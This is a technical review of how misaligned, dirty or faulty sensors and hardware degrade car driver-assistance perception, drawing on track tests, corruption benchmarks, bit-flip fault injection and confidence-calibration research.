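Föll (2026), in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, describes a more carefully controlled test of a newer car by the German inspection company DEKRA. Engineers mounted the car's windscreen camera on a turntable with adjustment wheels so they could turn it by small amounts. A driving robot kept the car on course to within two centimetres, and the team recorded five identical runs of each of three scenarios. In the first, a child dummy stepped out from behind parked cars as the test car approached at 30 km/h. In the second, the test car approached a foam car from behind at 50 km/h while the foam car moved at 20 km/h. In the third, both cars were travelling at 50 km/h when the foam car braked sharply.

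The project manager, Felix Linke, said that replacing a windscreen without recalibrating the camera can shift the camera's view by 3 to 5 degrees, and that the car would show no error message. With the camera misaligned, the car braked fractions of a second later and could stop a few centimetres further on. It still avoided a collision in the runs that Föll describes.

These effects are surprisingly small. If the shift were sideways, an error of 3 to 5 degrees would misplace an object 50 metres away by 2.6 to 4.4 metres, five to eight times as far as the worst camera did in the Civic tests. The car may have relied on its radar, or its software may have estimated the camera's new angle and corrected for it. Föll does not name the car or give the measured delays, and the two descriptions of the effect are hard to reconcile. At 30 km/h a car covers 83 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so stopping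 a few centimetres later means a delay of less than a hundredth of a second. The test supports the claim that a camera can be several degrees out without triggering a warning, but it does not make clear how much safety is lost. DEKRA, which sells vehicle inspections, concludes that annual inspections should include these sensors.

A much worse result comes from Ascential, which sells calibration equipment. Ascential's *The importance of ADAS calibration for collision prevention and road safety* (2025) reports tests of one 2024 Nissan Altima at an independent track. The testers first drove the car as they found it, with 12,900 miles on the odometer. They also tested it with its camera and radar disturbed and not recalibrated, after a poor calibration (with sun glare and sloping ground, for example), and after a good calibration in the company's own facility.

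| State of the sensors | Stationary or slower car ahead | Pedestrian dummy | Average gap left to the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | avoided every time | sometimes hit | 0.46 m |
| Disturbed, not recalibrated | hit every time | hit every time | 0 |
| Poor calibration | avoided every time | avoided every time | 1.49 m |
| Good calibration | avoided every time | avoided every time | 1.28 m |

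With its sensors disturbed, the Altima did not brake at all for the car target and gave no lane warnings. Ascential's account does not state the misalignment angles, although an executive, Brunno Moretti, said that the camera can be clamped into its bracket "a few degrees" off. Because the testers disturbed the camera and the radar together, nobody can tell which was responsible. The software may also have switched the functions off after detecting a problem, which would look the same to the driver unless a warning appeared. The data contain at least one inconsistency, because Ascential lists a minimum distance of over four metres between the disturbed car and the car target, which it hit every time.

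The difference between good and poor calibration was smaller than the company's conclusions imply. The car stopped slightly further from the pedestrian after the poor calibration. After the good calibration, pedestrian alerts came earlier and more consistently, and lane warnings on the right came at 19 centimetres instead of 9.

Autobody News' *Testing Indicates ADAS May Also ‘Drift’ or Need Calibration After Normal Use* reports that the untouched car failed to stop in four of seven tests. Moretti also concluded from this that a year of potholes had moved the sensors, so calibration should become routine maintenance. The failures must have been in the pedestrian tests, since the car avoided the other target every time. But its lane warnings worked as well as they did after the good calibration, which is hard to reconcile with a drifted camera. If the calibrated car also had seven pedestrian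 runs, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as four failures against none about 7% of the time. Insurance claims data cited in IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* also show no general loss of benefit in Subarus and Hondas more than five years old. Moretti acknowledged that this was one study of one vehicle, at a cost of about $100,000, and told repairers that calibration would bring them more revenue.

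Ascential also repeats the Civic result incorrectly, as a 60% loss of reaction time. The fall from 1.5 to 0.9 seconds is 40%.

### Rotating sensors in software

At $100,000 a car, track tests will never cover many combinations of sensor, angle and scene. Researchers can instead try thousands of combinations by adding a known error to recordings from a well-calibrated vehicle. They may rotate the laser points or change the stored camera position. They then run an object detector on the altered data and compare its output with the known positions of cars and pedestrians.

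Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, tested four detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. They turned the LiDAR by 3° relative to the vehicle in one test and the camera by 3° the opposite way in another. The angle between the two sensors was the same both times, but detection fell substantially only when the LiDAR was turned.

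A misaligned LiDAR lowers these detectors' scores more than a misaligned camera does, because they take an object's position mainly from the LiDAR and use the camera mostly to help identify it. If the LiDAR has turned by 3°, the detector places an object 50 metres away 2.6 metres to one side. If the camera has turned, the detector matches image information to the wrong laser points, but the points are still in the right place. The scoring increases the difference because it also depends on where the detector places each object.

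*CalibSwitch* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) also supports this explanation. It reports a detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed objects with false detections. The detector scored 68.4 with the correct camera position, 62.2 with no camera, and 61.8 with a meaningless default position for the camera. Even a completely wrong position was therefore only slightly worse than having no camera.

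This finding does not show that misaligned cameras are safe in ordinary cars. The Civic, for example, had no LiDAR to fall back on. Changing a stored number also does not reproduce every effect of turning a real camera, which loses part of its original view and looks through a different part of the glass. The vehicle's motion in a recording cannot change in response to the detector, so these tests produce detection scores but no braking distances or impact speeds.

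Tahiraj and colleagues also built a system to detect a misaligned LiDAR from how the scene appears to move. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to move straight backwards. If the LiDAR has turned, they also appear to drift sideways. The system estimates how each laser point moves between scans and uses a neural network to detect the pattern a turned sensor would produce.

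The system classified 81% of test samples correctly. It caught 90% of alignment errors between 2° and 5° and about 80% of those between 0.5° and 2°, but raised a false alarm on 26% of correctly aligned samples. If one car in 100 had a misaligned LiDAR, only about one alarm in 31 would be genuine. A car could combine many samples before raising an alarm, which would help to the extent that the system's mistakes differ from one moment to the next. The system caught only 25% of errors in pitch alone, because a tilt moves the whole scene up or down and leaves little pattern to recognise. The researchers also removed moving objects using the dataset's labels, which a car on the road would not have.

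### How a car can recalibrate itself while driving

Online calibration detects an alignment error, estimates its size from ordinary driving data and corrects it, without a workshop or a target board. *RLCNet* (Cholakkal, Arrigoni and Braghin, 2025) describes a system that does this for a camera, a LiDAR and a radar together.

The method first uses the stored calibration to project the LiDAR and radar points onto the camera image. If the calibration is wrong, the laser points from a lamp post land beside the lamp post in the image. A neural network compares the image with the projected points and estimates the rotation and shift that would align them. It makes a separate estimate for each pair of sensors.

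Those three estimates have to agree, so going from the radar to the camera directly must give the same result as going through the LiDAR. The system adjusts the estimates over four rounds to bring them closer to agreement, then applies the correction and projects the points again. A second network, trained on smaller errors, estimates the remaining error. The system uses five networks in succession, the first trained on errors of up to 10° and the last on errors of up to 1°.

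An estimate from a single frame can be wrong, so the system averages its estimates over time, giving recent ones more weight, and discards outliers. Averaging over a longer period suppresses more noise but makes the system slower to respond when a stone or a parking bump has moved the sensor.

On recordings from the Dutch city of Delft, the average remaining error for a single frame was 0.22° to 0.24°, depending on the pair of sensors. An error of 0.22° displaces a point 50 metres away by at most about 19 centimetres, well below the error that caused problems for the Civic. Cholakkal and colleagues produced both the training and the test errors by adding random rotations and shifts to well-calibrated recordings, so the test does not show how well the system handles a bracket that loosens gradually.

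### When a correction makes things worse

Comparing two sensors reveals that they disagree, but not which of them has moved. Tahiraj and colleagues point out that the usual methods always correct the LiDAR to match the camera. If a new windscreen has turned the camera by 3° while the LiDAR is still correctly aimed, such a method rotates the LiDAR data by 3° to match. A monitor that checks only whether the sensors agree then reports that the problem is solved, although both are now wrong relative to the car. The detector, which had been getting correct positions from the LiDAR, now shifts objects 50 metres away by 2.6 metres to one side.

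The estimate can also be wrong. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested a traditional method that searches for the correction that best aligns image edges with sudden jumps in LiDAR distance. They used recordings from 27 drives and added either mild errors (rotations of 0.5° to 2° and shifts of 2 to 10 centimetres) or severe ones (rotations of 5° to 10° and shifts of 20 to 35 centimetres). For the mild errors, the method increased the average rotation error from 1.25° to 6.24°. For the severe ones, it reduced the rotation error only from 7.52° to 7.34° and increased the position error.

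The method fails because streets contain many edges unrelated to distance, such as shadows, foliage and road texture. The search can find a position where the laser points line up with these edges better than they line up with the correct edges at the true position. In a check on a sample of mild errors, it ended in such a false match 93% of the time. For severe errors, combining 20 frames reduced the rotation error by 2.5° but increased the position error by 18 centimetres, so a test that measured only rotation would have missed the increase.

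Ma and Yan then tested how the corrected calibration affects a program that relies on it. The program tracks the car's path by adding up its estimated movement from frame to frame, so errors accumulate. They used 15 further drives, with the calibration correct, mildly wrong or severely wrong. The average path error was 7.5 metres when they left the calibration alone, 4.5 metres with the true calibration, and 20.5 metres when the system applied every correction.

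Ma and Yan tried to build a gate that would accept only trustworthy corrections, so they looked for a confidence score that separated helpful corrections from harmful ones. One score seemed good enough when they pooled mild and severe errors, ranking a random helpful correction above a random harmful one about 75% of the time. But the score was mostly distinguishing severe errors, where corrections helped more often, from mild ones. Among the mild errors alone, the figure was 51%, little better than chance. No setting of the final gate met their safety limit while still letting useful corrections through, so it accepted none of 2,748 candidates. The path error stayed at 7.5 metres, which avoided the harm of bad corrections but left the original misalignment uncorrected.

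Zhang and colleagues had more success with a learned gate. Their system estimates the camera's position for every frame, and a second network determines whether to adopt the new estimate or keep the current one. It bases this on the quality of the data, such as image sharpness and how much of the scene the LiDAR covers, and on whether recent estimates agree. A strange estimate from a dark, blurred frame is probably noise, but several similar estimates from clear frames suggest that the camera has moved. In training, the penalty for making the calibration worse was three times the reward for an equal improvement.

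They tested it on recordings in which two-thirds of the sequences included a sudden, lasting change in the sensors' positions:

| Policy | Estimates adopted | Adopted estimates that made calibration worse | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first estimate | none | none | 62.4 |
| Adopt every estimate | 35,214 | 49.2% | 64.6 |
| Learned gate | 3,415 | 0.54% | 66.0 |

The percentages amount to about 17,300 harmful updates without the gate and 18 with it.

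The two papers reach different conclusions about constant correction partly because their tests start from different calibrations. Ma and Yan included cars whose calibration was already exact, where any change does harm. Zhang and colleagues started every sequence from their own system's first estimate, which usually left room for improvement, since those estimates were wrong by 5.9° on average in a separate accuracy test. They also added large disturbances, up to 15° about each axis and up to a metre. A method that helps after a disturbance of that size can still harm a car that left the factory correctly calibrated. The detector scored lower with the system's estimates (66.1) than with the vehicle's nominal sensor positions (68.1).

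Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate on two real vehicles, one of them a road vehicle with three cameras. On the road vehicle, the gate accepted about 2% of the estimates, and the average rotation error was 3.8°, compared with 4.9° when the first estimate was kept throughout. This is still more than six times the misalignment at which the Civic hit its obstacle at 20 mph. Correcting an error as small as the Civic's would need the precision that Cholakkal and colleagues achieved on recordings, and a gate that keeps the existing calibration when it is better than the new estimate.

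## Tests with dirt, rain, sensor noise and chip faults

Water or dirt on the glass in front of a camera degrades the picture even when the camera is aimed correctly. A fault in the computer that processes the picture can also produce a wrong answer, even if the picture is good. Researchers create both kinds of fault deliberately, on test tracks and in software.

### Rain and dirt on the windscreen

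For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the US motoring association AAA ran track tests on four 2020 models: the Buick Enclave, Hyundai Santa Fe, Toyota RAV4 and Volkswagen Tiguan. To imitate rain, the team sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at medium speed. To imitate dirt, it stamped a mixture of dirt and insect particles onto the glass around the camera. The road stayed dry and the team did not spray the radar, so the tests measured only the effect on the camera.

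In the lane-keeping tests, each car drove at 45 mph (72 km/h) four times in each condition while the driver barely touched the wheel. In the braking tests, the cars approached a stationary dummy car, with four runs planned at each of two speeds. AAA left out the Tiguan's braking results because its emergency brake turned out to use only radar.

| Condition | Car left the lane | Hit the dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) | Hit the dummy at 35 mph (56 km/h) |
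|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and dry | 1 of 16 runs | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Rain | 6 of 16 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| Dirt | 2 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

AAA's headline figure for lane keeping in rain is higher than the table's, with the car crossing a lane line in 11 of 16 runs (69%). AAA gave no matching count for the other conditions, so the table counts the runs in which AAA described the car as leaving the lane or the road. The Tiguan did so in all four of its rain runs. AAA also reported a 17% collision rate in rain at 25 mph, based on two collisions in 12 planned runs. The team drove only ten of those runs, because it stopped testing the RAV4 at that speed after two impacts, so the actual rate was 20%.

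Rain mainly affected one car, the RAV4, which hit the dummy in five of its six rain runs and in none of its eight clean ones. If rain made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the rain runs by chance only about 0.3% of the time, or about 1% after adjusting for having picked the worst of three cars. The Buick and the Hyundai together had one light impact in 16 rain runs and two in 16 clean runs.

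In two of its rain runs, the RAV4 started braking at the normal distance but still hit the dummy. In the first, it started braking 17.8 metres away, as it did with a clean windscreen, and hit the dummy at 12 mph (19 km/h). In the second, from 35 mph, it started braking 23 metres away and hit the dummy at 22 mph (36 km/h). AAA counted braking as started once deceleration exceeded 0.1 *g*, so the car must have braked too gently afterwards or released the brakes. The water may have stopped the camera from detecting the dummy. A test that recorded only when braking started would have missed both failures.

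The dirt had little effect, but the evidence is limited. By the 3/*p* rule, 24 runs without a collision rule out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 12%. AAA used a single moderate pattern of spots and warned that denser dirt could give different results.

### Heavy rain and fog in newer cars

The German motoring club ADAC has since tested six newer cars in a hall that can produce downpours, dense fog and the glare of a low sun. According to Avto-magazin's *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026), no car completed every scenario without an error. 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies, reports in *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* that the cars drove at 30 km/h towards a stationary car or a crossing pedestrian, and that the team repeated each run several times.

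A Mercedes-Benz CLA did best and stopped without a collision even in dense fog, so a good system had enough time to brake. But it once detected a crossing pedestrian, began to brake and then suddenly stopped braking for no obvious reason. A Nio EL6, which has a radar as well as a camera, reacted inadequately or not at all when visibility fell below 20 metres. A Tesla that relies on cameras alone coped with rain and light fog, but in harder conditions it detected the obstacle or warned the driver without braking.

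In a test reported by Avto-magazin, a BYD practically stopped reacting in heavy rain and dense fog and did not warn the driver that its systems were limited. The magazine does not give the number of runs or the impact speeds, so the results can be used to rank the tested cars roughly but not to calculate failure rates.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, made consistent performance under realistic variations in conditions a core part of its 2026 tests, as Palao, Schram and colleagues describe in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measure how the added variations affect what the sensors detect.

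### How corruption benchmarks work

A weather hall can test only a few cars in a few kinds of weather. A corruption benchmark is a cheaper test of the perception software alone. Researchers take recordings in which people have labelled every object, use a program to corrupt them at several levels of severity, and compare a model's scores on the original and corrupted versions.

*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) gives a formula for simulating darkness. The program replaces each pixel's brightness *I*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with *I*^γ. With γ = 3, a pixel at 0.5 falls to 0.125. The program then adds random noise roughly in proportion to the square root of the new brightness, because a real sensor produces a grainier picture in low light. The noise added to that pixel is half what it would have been at 0.5, but the signal is a quarter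 as strong, so the noise doubles relative to the signal.

Test programs corrupt LiDAR data by moving, deleting or adding points. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates fog by removing laser points at a rate that depends on distance and weakening the rest. Its simulated rain removes points at random and shifts others slightly, and its simulated snow also adds false points.

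The method became popular with ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applied 15 types of corruption at five strengths to a standard collection of labelled photographs. Later benchmarks applied the idea to driving. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, each named after the driving dataset it corrupts, and Robo3D, which covers bad weather, external disturbances and sensor failures. Robo3D's eight types of corruption include missing laser beams and interference between LiDARs, according to *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026).

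The usual summary score is the mean corruption error. For each type of corruption, researchers add up the model's errors at all strengths and divide by the errors of a fixed reference model. They then average these ratios, so a score below 100% means fewer errors than the reference model. A generally more accurate model can reach a low score even if corruption lowers its accuracy by as many points as the reference model's, so some papers also report retention, the share of its score on clean inputs that a model keeps on corrupted ones.

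*MambaFusion* (2026) tests a detector that combines cameras with LiDAR. The detector kept between 99.2% and 100% of its score when the test program thinned out the laser points, cut holes in the scan or added interference. It did much worse when the program disturbed the correction for the car's own movement during a scan. In that test, it beat an earlier detector, RoboFusion, by 9.1 points, or 21.7%, which implies a score of about 51 out of 100.

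Average scores can hide dangerous failures. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) averages scores over five strengths of rain, fog and sunlight. A detector that scores 80, 78, 70, 40 and 10 as fog thickens has the same average as one that scores 60, 58, 56, 53 and 51, but the first detects almost nothing in the thickest fog. A good score on simulated fog is also weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar disturbances if the developers trained it on the same simulated fog.

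### What a second sensor protects against

Adding a sensor of another type helps when one sensor loses information that the other still has. In Zhang and colleagues' calibration tests, for example, the detector kept most of its score without its cameras. Losing the LiDAR usually reduces accuracy more than losing the cameras. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tested several combined detectors, and all lost much more accuracy when the LiDAR data was damaged than when the camera images were.

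A camera measures distance poorly, which lowers its score in 3D object detection. On undamaged recordings from the KITTI dataset, *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* lists an average score of 83 for a detector that uses only LiDAR and 9 for one that uses only a single camera. These scores depend on placing a three-dimensional box around each object, and a camera-only detector may recognise a car correctly but place it several metres too far away.

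A network that combines camera and LiDAR data also has to learn to work without one of them. If both sensors worked throughout training, a black image from a failed camera is unfamiliar, and the network mixes it with the good LiDAR data. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that the usual designs lose substantial accuracy when data from either sensor are missing or noisy, and adds a module to handle such cases. Another remedy, used in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, is to switch off one sensor at random during training so that the network learns to rely on the other.

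Neither remedy helps much when the same weather degrades the data from both sensors. *MambaFusion* beat RoboFusion by an average of 8.4 points when the program added noise to the camera images, but scored 1.9 points lower than RoboFusion in simulated snow, which degrades both images and laser points.

Some tasks also depend on one sensor. Radar cannot detect paint on a flat road, as AAA explains, so it cannot take over lane keeping from a camera that can no longer detect the lane lines. The Tiguan's radar could still have operated the emergency brake while the car was drifting out of its lane in the simulated rain.

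### How well artificial damage predicts real damage

In the best-known comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers on artificial corruptions and on photographs that differed naturally from the training set. Models that resisted the artificial corruptions often had little or no advantage on the natural differences. This is a good reason not to assume that simulated rain predicts performance in real rain, but it does not settle the question, because the natural differences came from newly collected photographs and video frames rather than from driving.

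Real rain and fog differ physically from simulated versions. Real drops bend light and are swept away by wipers, and real fog scatters headlight beams back at the camera. Real rain also wets the tyres as well as the windscreen, so AAA's test on a dry track probably understated the danger. Some researchers use real fog under controlled conditions. One dataset in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* includes 1,500 labelled samples from a fog chamber alongside about 12,000 others.

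Wear is harder to reproduce because it develops over years. None of Robo3D's eight corruption types represents a sensor cover that grit has slowly scratched. The benchmarks are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing two versions of a model on identical data, but converting their scores into a failure rate on the road would require recordings from worn sensors and real weather.

### How one wrong bit spreads

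A computer stores a network's weights, and the activations that each layer passes to the next, as strings of bits. Radiation, ageing or an unstable voltage can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one bit gives the sign *s*, eight give the exponent *e* and 23 give the mantissa *m*, which normally lies between 1 and 2:

*w* = (−1)^*s* × *m* × 2^(*e* − 127)

A flipped mantissa bit changes the number by at most half its value. A flipped exponent bit has a far larger effect, as *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives. If *j* is the bit's position in the exponent, counting from zero, the flip multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^*j*). For a weight of 0.5 the results are:

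| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Every number smaller than 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so for most weights a flip there produces a huge number. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, applies each weight at every position in the picture, so one huge weight corrupts a whole map of activations. The next layer then mixes that map into its own results. The error affects every frame until the computer reloads the weight, whereas a flipped activation affects only the current frame unless the system carries information over to the next. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, which can remove an error.

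Fault injection experiments measure these effects by flipping bits deliberately. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) tested a network for detecting anomalies in satellite data. Damage began at about the 20th bit and peaked at the 25th, in the exponent. Flips from 1 to 0 did little harm. This fits the table, because shrinking a weight to almost nothing removes only one small contribution to the result, whereas an enormous weight dominates the result.

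The effect of a bit flip also depends on the original value. *TreeFI* (2026) made 65,536 single-bit changes for each of two bit positions in a small image network, and the same flip ruined accuracy for some original values and had no visible effect for others. This happens because the same flip can shrink one number and enlarge another. Flipping bit 27, which is in the exponent, turns an activation of 1.5 into about 0.00002 but turns 2.5 into 163,840.

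Many vehicle chips store numbers in fixed-point formats, which have no exponent. In these formats, flips in the sign bit and the high-order bits still do the most damage, according to *RAPID-DNN* (2026), but the damage has a limit. In a typical eight-bit format, the worst single flip moves a weight by half the range, or 128 of 256 levels.

The most alarming published figures come from deliberate attacks. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits. The attackers searched for the most damaging bits among about 93 million, and a random fault is very unlikely to hit that combination. Experiments that flip bits at random represent natural faults better, but they measure only how much harm a flip does once it has happened. Estimating the danger in a car also requires knowing how often bits flip in its particular chip. *Characterizing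 the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cautions that fault rates from reprogrammable test chips do not apply directly to finished commercial chips.

### Processors that compute wrongly without an error signal

The best evidence that chip faults occur in ordinary use comes from large data centres. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. These cores sometimes gave wrong answers without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption.

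In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta found that files were disappearing during decompression because one processor core sometimes calculated a file's size as zero. In tests, the core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it did many similar calculations correctly.

Silent data corruption also affects chips that run neural networks. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors, and attributed six of the interruptions to silent data corruption. The count covers only the corruption that Meta noticed. Data centre operators can compare results across thousands of machines, but a car usually has no second machine running the same calculation.

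### What protection costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common scheme adds eight bits to every 64, which takes 12.5% more memory. It corrects any single flipped bit in that group and detects any two. This protects stored weights well but doesn't detect errors a processor core makes when multiplying them.

A range check catches some of those errors. Engineers record the largest activation in each layer during normal operation, and the software caps or rejects anything much larger. This requires about one comparison per value. The check would catch the activation of 163,840 but miss the one that shrank from 1.5 to almost zero. It could also cap a legitimate but unusual value.

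Running the same computation on two processors and comparing their answers with a circuit catches more errors, but roughly doubles the hardware and energy needed. A mismatch shows that an error occurred but not which processor made it, so a system that must keep running needs three copies and a majority vote. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) reduces this overhead by triplicating only the weights that matter most to the network's output. If those were 5% of the weights, storage would grow by 10% instead of 200%. The vote cannot correct mistakes from training because all three copies share them.

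A periodic self-test runs a calculation with a known answer. It needs little extra hardware, but it takes processor time and cannot find a bit flip that has disappeared before the test runs. As with proof tests, running the self-test more often shortens the time a permanent fault stays hidden. However, Meta's faulty core would have passed any self-test that did not include the numbers it got wrong.

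Using one of these methods everywhere is rarely practical. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, argue that protecting one layer of a system, such as the hardware, in isolation takes too much power, chip area and time for most embedded computers. They recommend dividing the protection between hardware, system software and the application. A car's designers might use error-correcting memory for the weights and range checks for the activations, and duplicate only the short program that makes the final decision to brake.

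## Whether confidence scores and monitors reveal degraded inputs

A dirty lens or a misaligned camera does less harm if the system detects the problem in time. The easiest warning sign to use would be the confidence score that a network already produces with each answer. If the scores fell whenever the picture got worse, the software could pass doubtful cases to a person or a backup system. Engineers can also add runtime monitors that look for other signs of trouble.

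### Measuring confidence calibration

The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used as their main yardstick. Testers sort *n* predictions into groups *B*₁ to *B*_M by confidence. In each group they take the difference between the average confidence, conf, and the share of correct answers, acc. They then average these differences, weighting each group by its size:

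ECE = Σ (|*B*_m| / *n*) × |acc(*B*_m) − conf(*B*_m)|

Suppose a pedestrian detector draws 1,000 boxes through a clean lens and another 1,000 through a hazy one:

| Average confidence | Boxes, clean lens | Correct | Boxes, hazy lens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 93% | 400 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 70% | 300 | 55% |
| 0.55 | 200 | 50% | 300 | 35% |

For the clean lens, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.035. For the hazy lens, it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.18. The share of correct boxes fell from 77.5% to 59%, but average confidence fell only from 0.81 to 0.77, so an engineer who watched confidence alone would see little of the decline.

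A network can have a low ECE even if its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a network that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. A detector's ECE also covers only the boxes it draws. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to score.

### One correction for every image

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were usually overconfident. Training rewards a network for giving high probabilities to correct answers, so even after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can improve its training score by becoming more confident.

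Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, uses a single number. For a yes-or-no question, the network's last layer produces a raw score *z*, and a fixed formula turns it into a probability. Temperature scaling first divides *z* by a temperature *T*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

A raw score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when the temperature *T* is 1 and 0.82 when *T* is 2. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away. Engineers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In one image classifier with 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%.

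The same *T* then applies to every image, clean or hazy. Guo and colleagues assumed that the images in use would resemble the ones used to choose *T*. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested temperature scaling on images distorted in 16 ways, each at five strengths. On a ten-class set of small photographs, it reduced the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049, but in the worst quarter of cases the ECE was still at least 0.18. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks lowered that threshold to 0.11. Five networks gave most of the benefit but needed five times the computation of one. On advertising data with scrambled categories, temperature scaling made the median calibration error slightly worse than no correction.

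Neural networks vary in how overconfident they are. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that some newer designs were among the best calibrated and that distribution shift affected their calibration less.

### Confident errors in recent tests

Later designs have not removed the problem, however. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean pictures to 34% at the third of five levels of cloud. At that level, temperature scaling did not reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) of the networks trained on satellite images, which was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it.

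Rejecting the 10% of pictures with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the remaining clean pictures, but the gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew, and for the most overconfident networks rejection lowered accuracy. Another method roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean pictures. Buyers cannot avoid this problem by choosing the network with the best confidence calibration in a clean test, because the ranking on clean pictures was almost unrelated to the ranking under cloud.

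Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why some networks remain confident when their inputs degrade. As image quality fell, internal representations changed less in networks trained on satellite images than in networks trained on ordinary photographs, although accuracy fell about as much in both. If the representation barely changes, the confidence calculated from it barely changes either. The evidence is a correlation across a small number of networks, and contrary to this explanation, the least overconfident network was one whose representation changed little.

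A move to another hospital can have a similar effect. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. They fitted temperatures on 202 images from the first system. All the temperatures were below 1, and they hardly changed the ECE on the second system's images. Average confidence in wrong answers rose for both networks and both conditions, for example from 0.72 to 0.76 in one network's wrong answers about fluid around the lungs. This rise follows from the formula, since any temperature below 1 raises confidence in every answer, although the paper presents it as a consistent finding. The ECE result is more informative because it shows that the correction from the first hospital system brought no reliable benefit at the second.

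The X-rays also show how a network can be confidently wrong. One of the networks usually relied on the upper right part of the chest when it correctly and confidently reported a collapsed lung, and it relied on the same area in all eight of its confident false reports.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that its correction gives a lower ECE than the standard ones at every strength of corruption, but its error still rises as the corruption gets stronger. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that temperature scaling did not help, because rescaling cannot add information that the scores lack. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) warns that corrupted inputs distort the confidence scores used to decide when a small network should pass an image to a larger one,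 so some images that need the larger network may never reach it.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled images not used in training. For each image, they calculate a penalty of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. They take the 90th smallest penalty as a cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose penalty would be no higher than the cut-off, and it will include the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

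If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its penalty is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With *n* images in place of the 99 and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the (*n* + 1)(1 − α)th smallest penalty, rounded up to a whole place. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets, such as "pedestrian or signpost", and a large set can serve as a warning.

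The 90% figure depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. Haze violates this assumption because hazy images tend to have higher penalties. If 30% of hazy images have penalties above the cut-off, their sets contain the right answer only 70% of the time, although the nominal figure is still 90%. The sets do not necessarily get larger in haze, because a network that is confidently wrong produces small ones.

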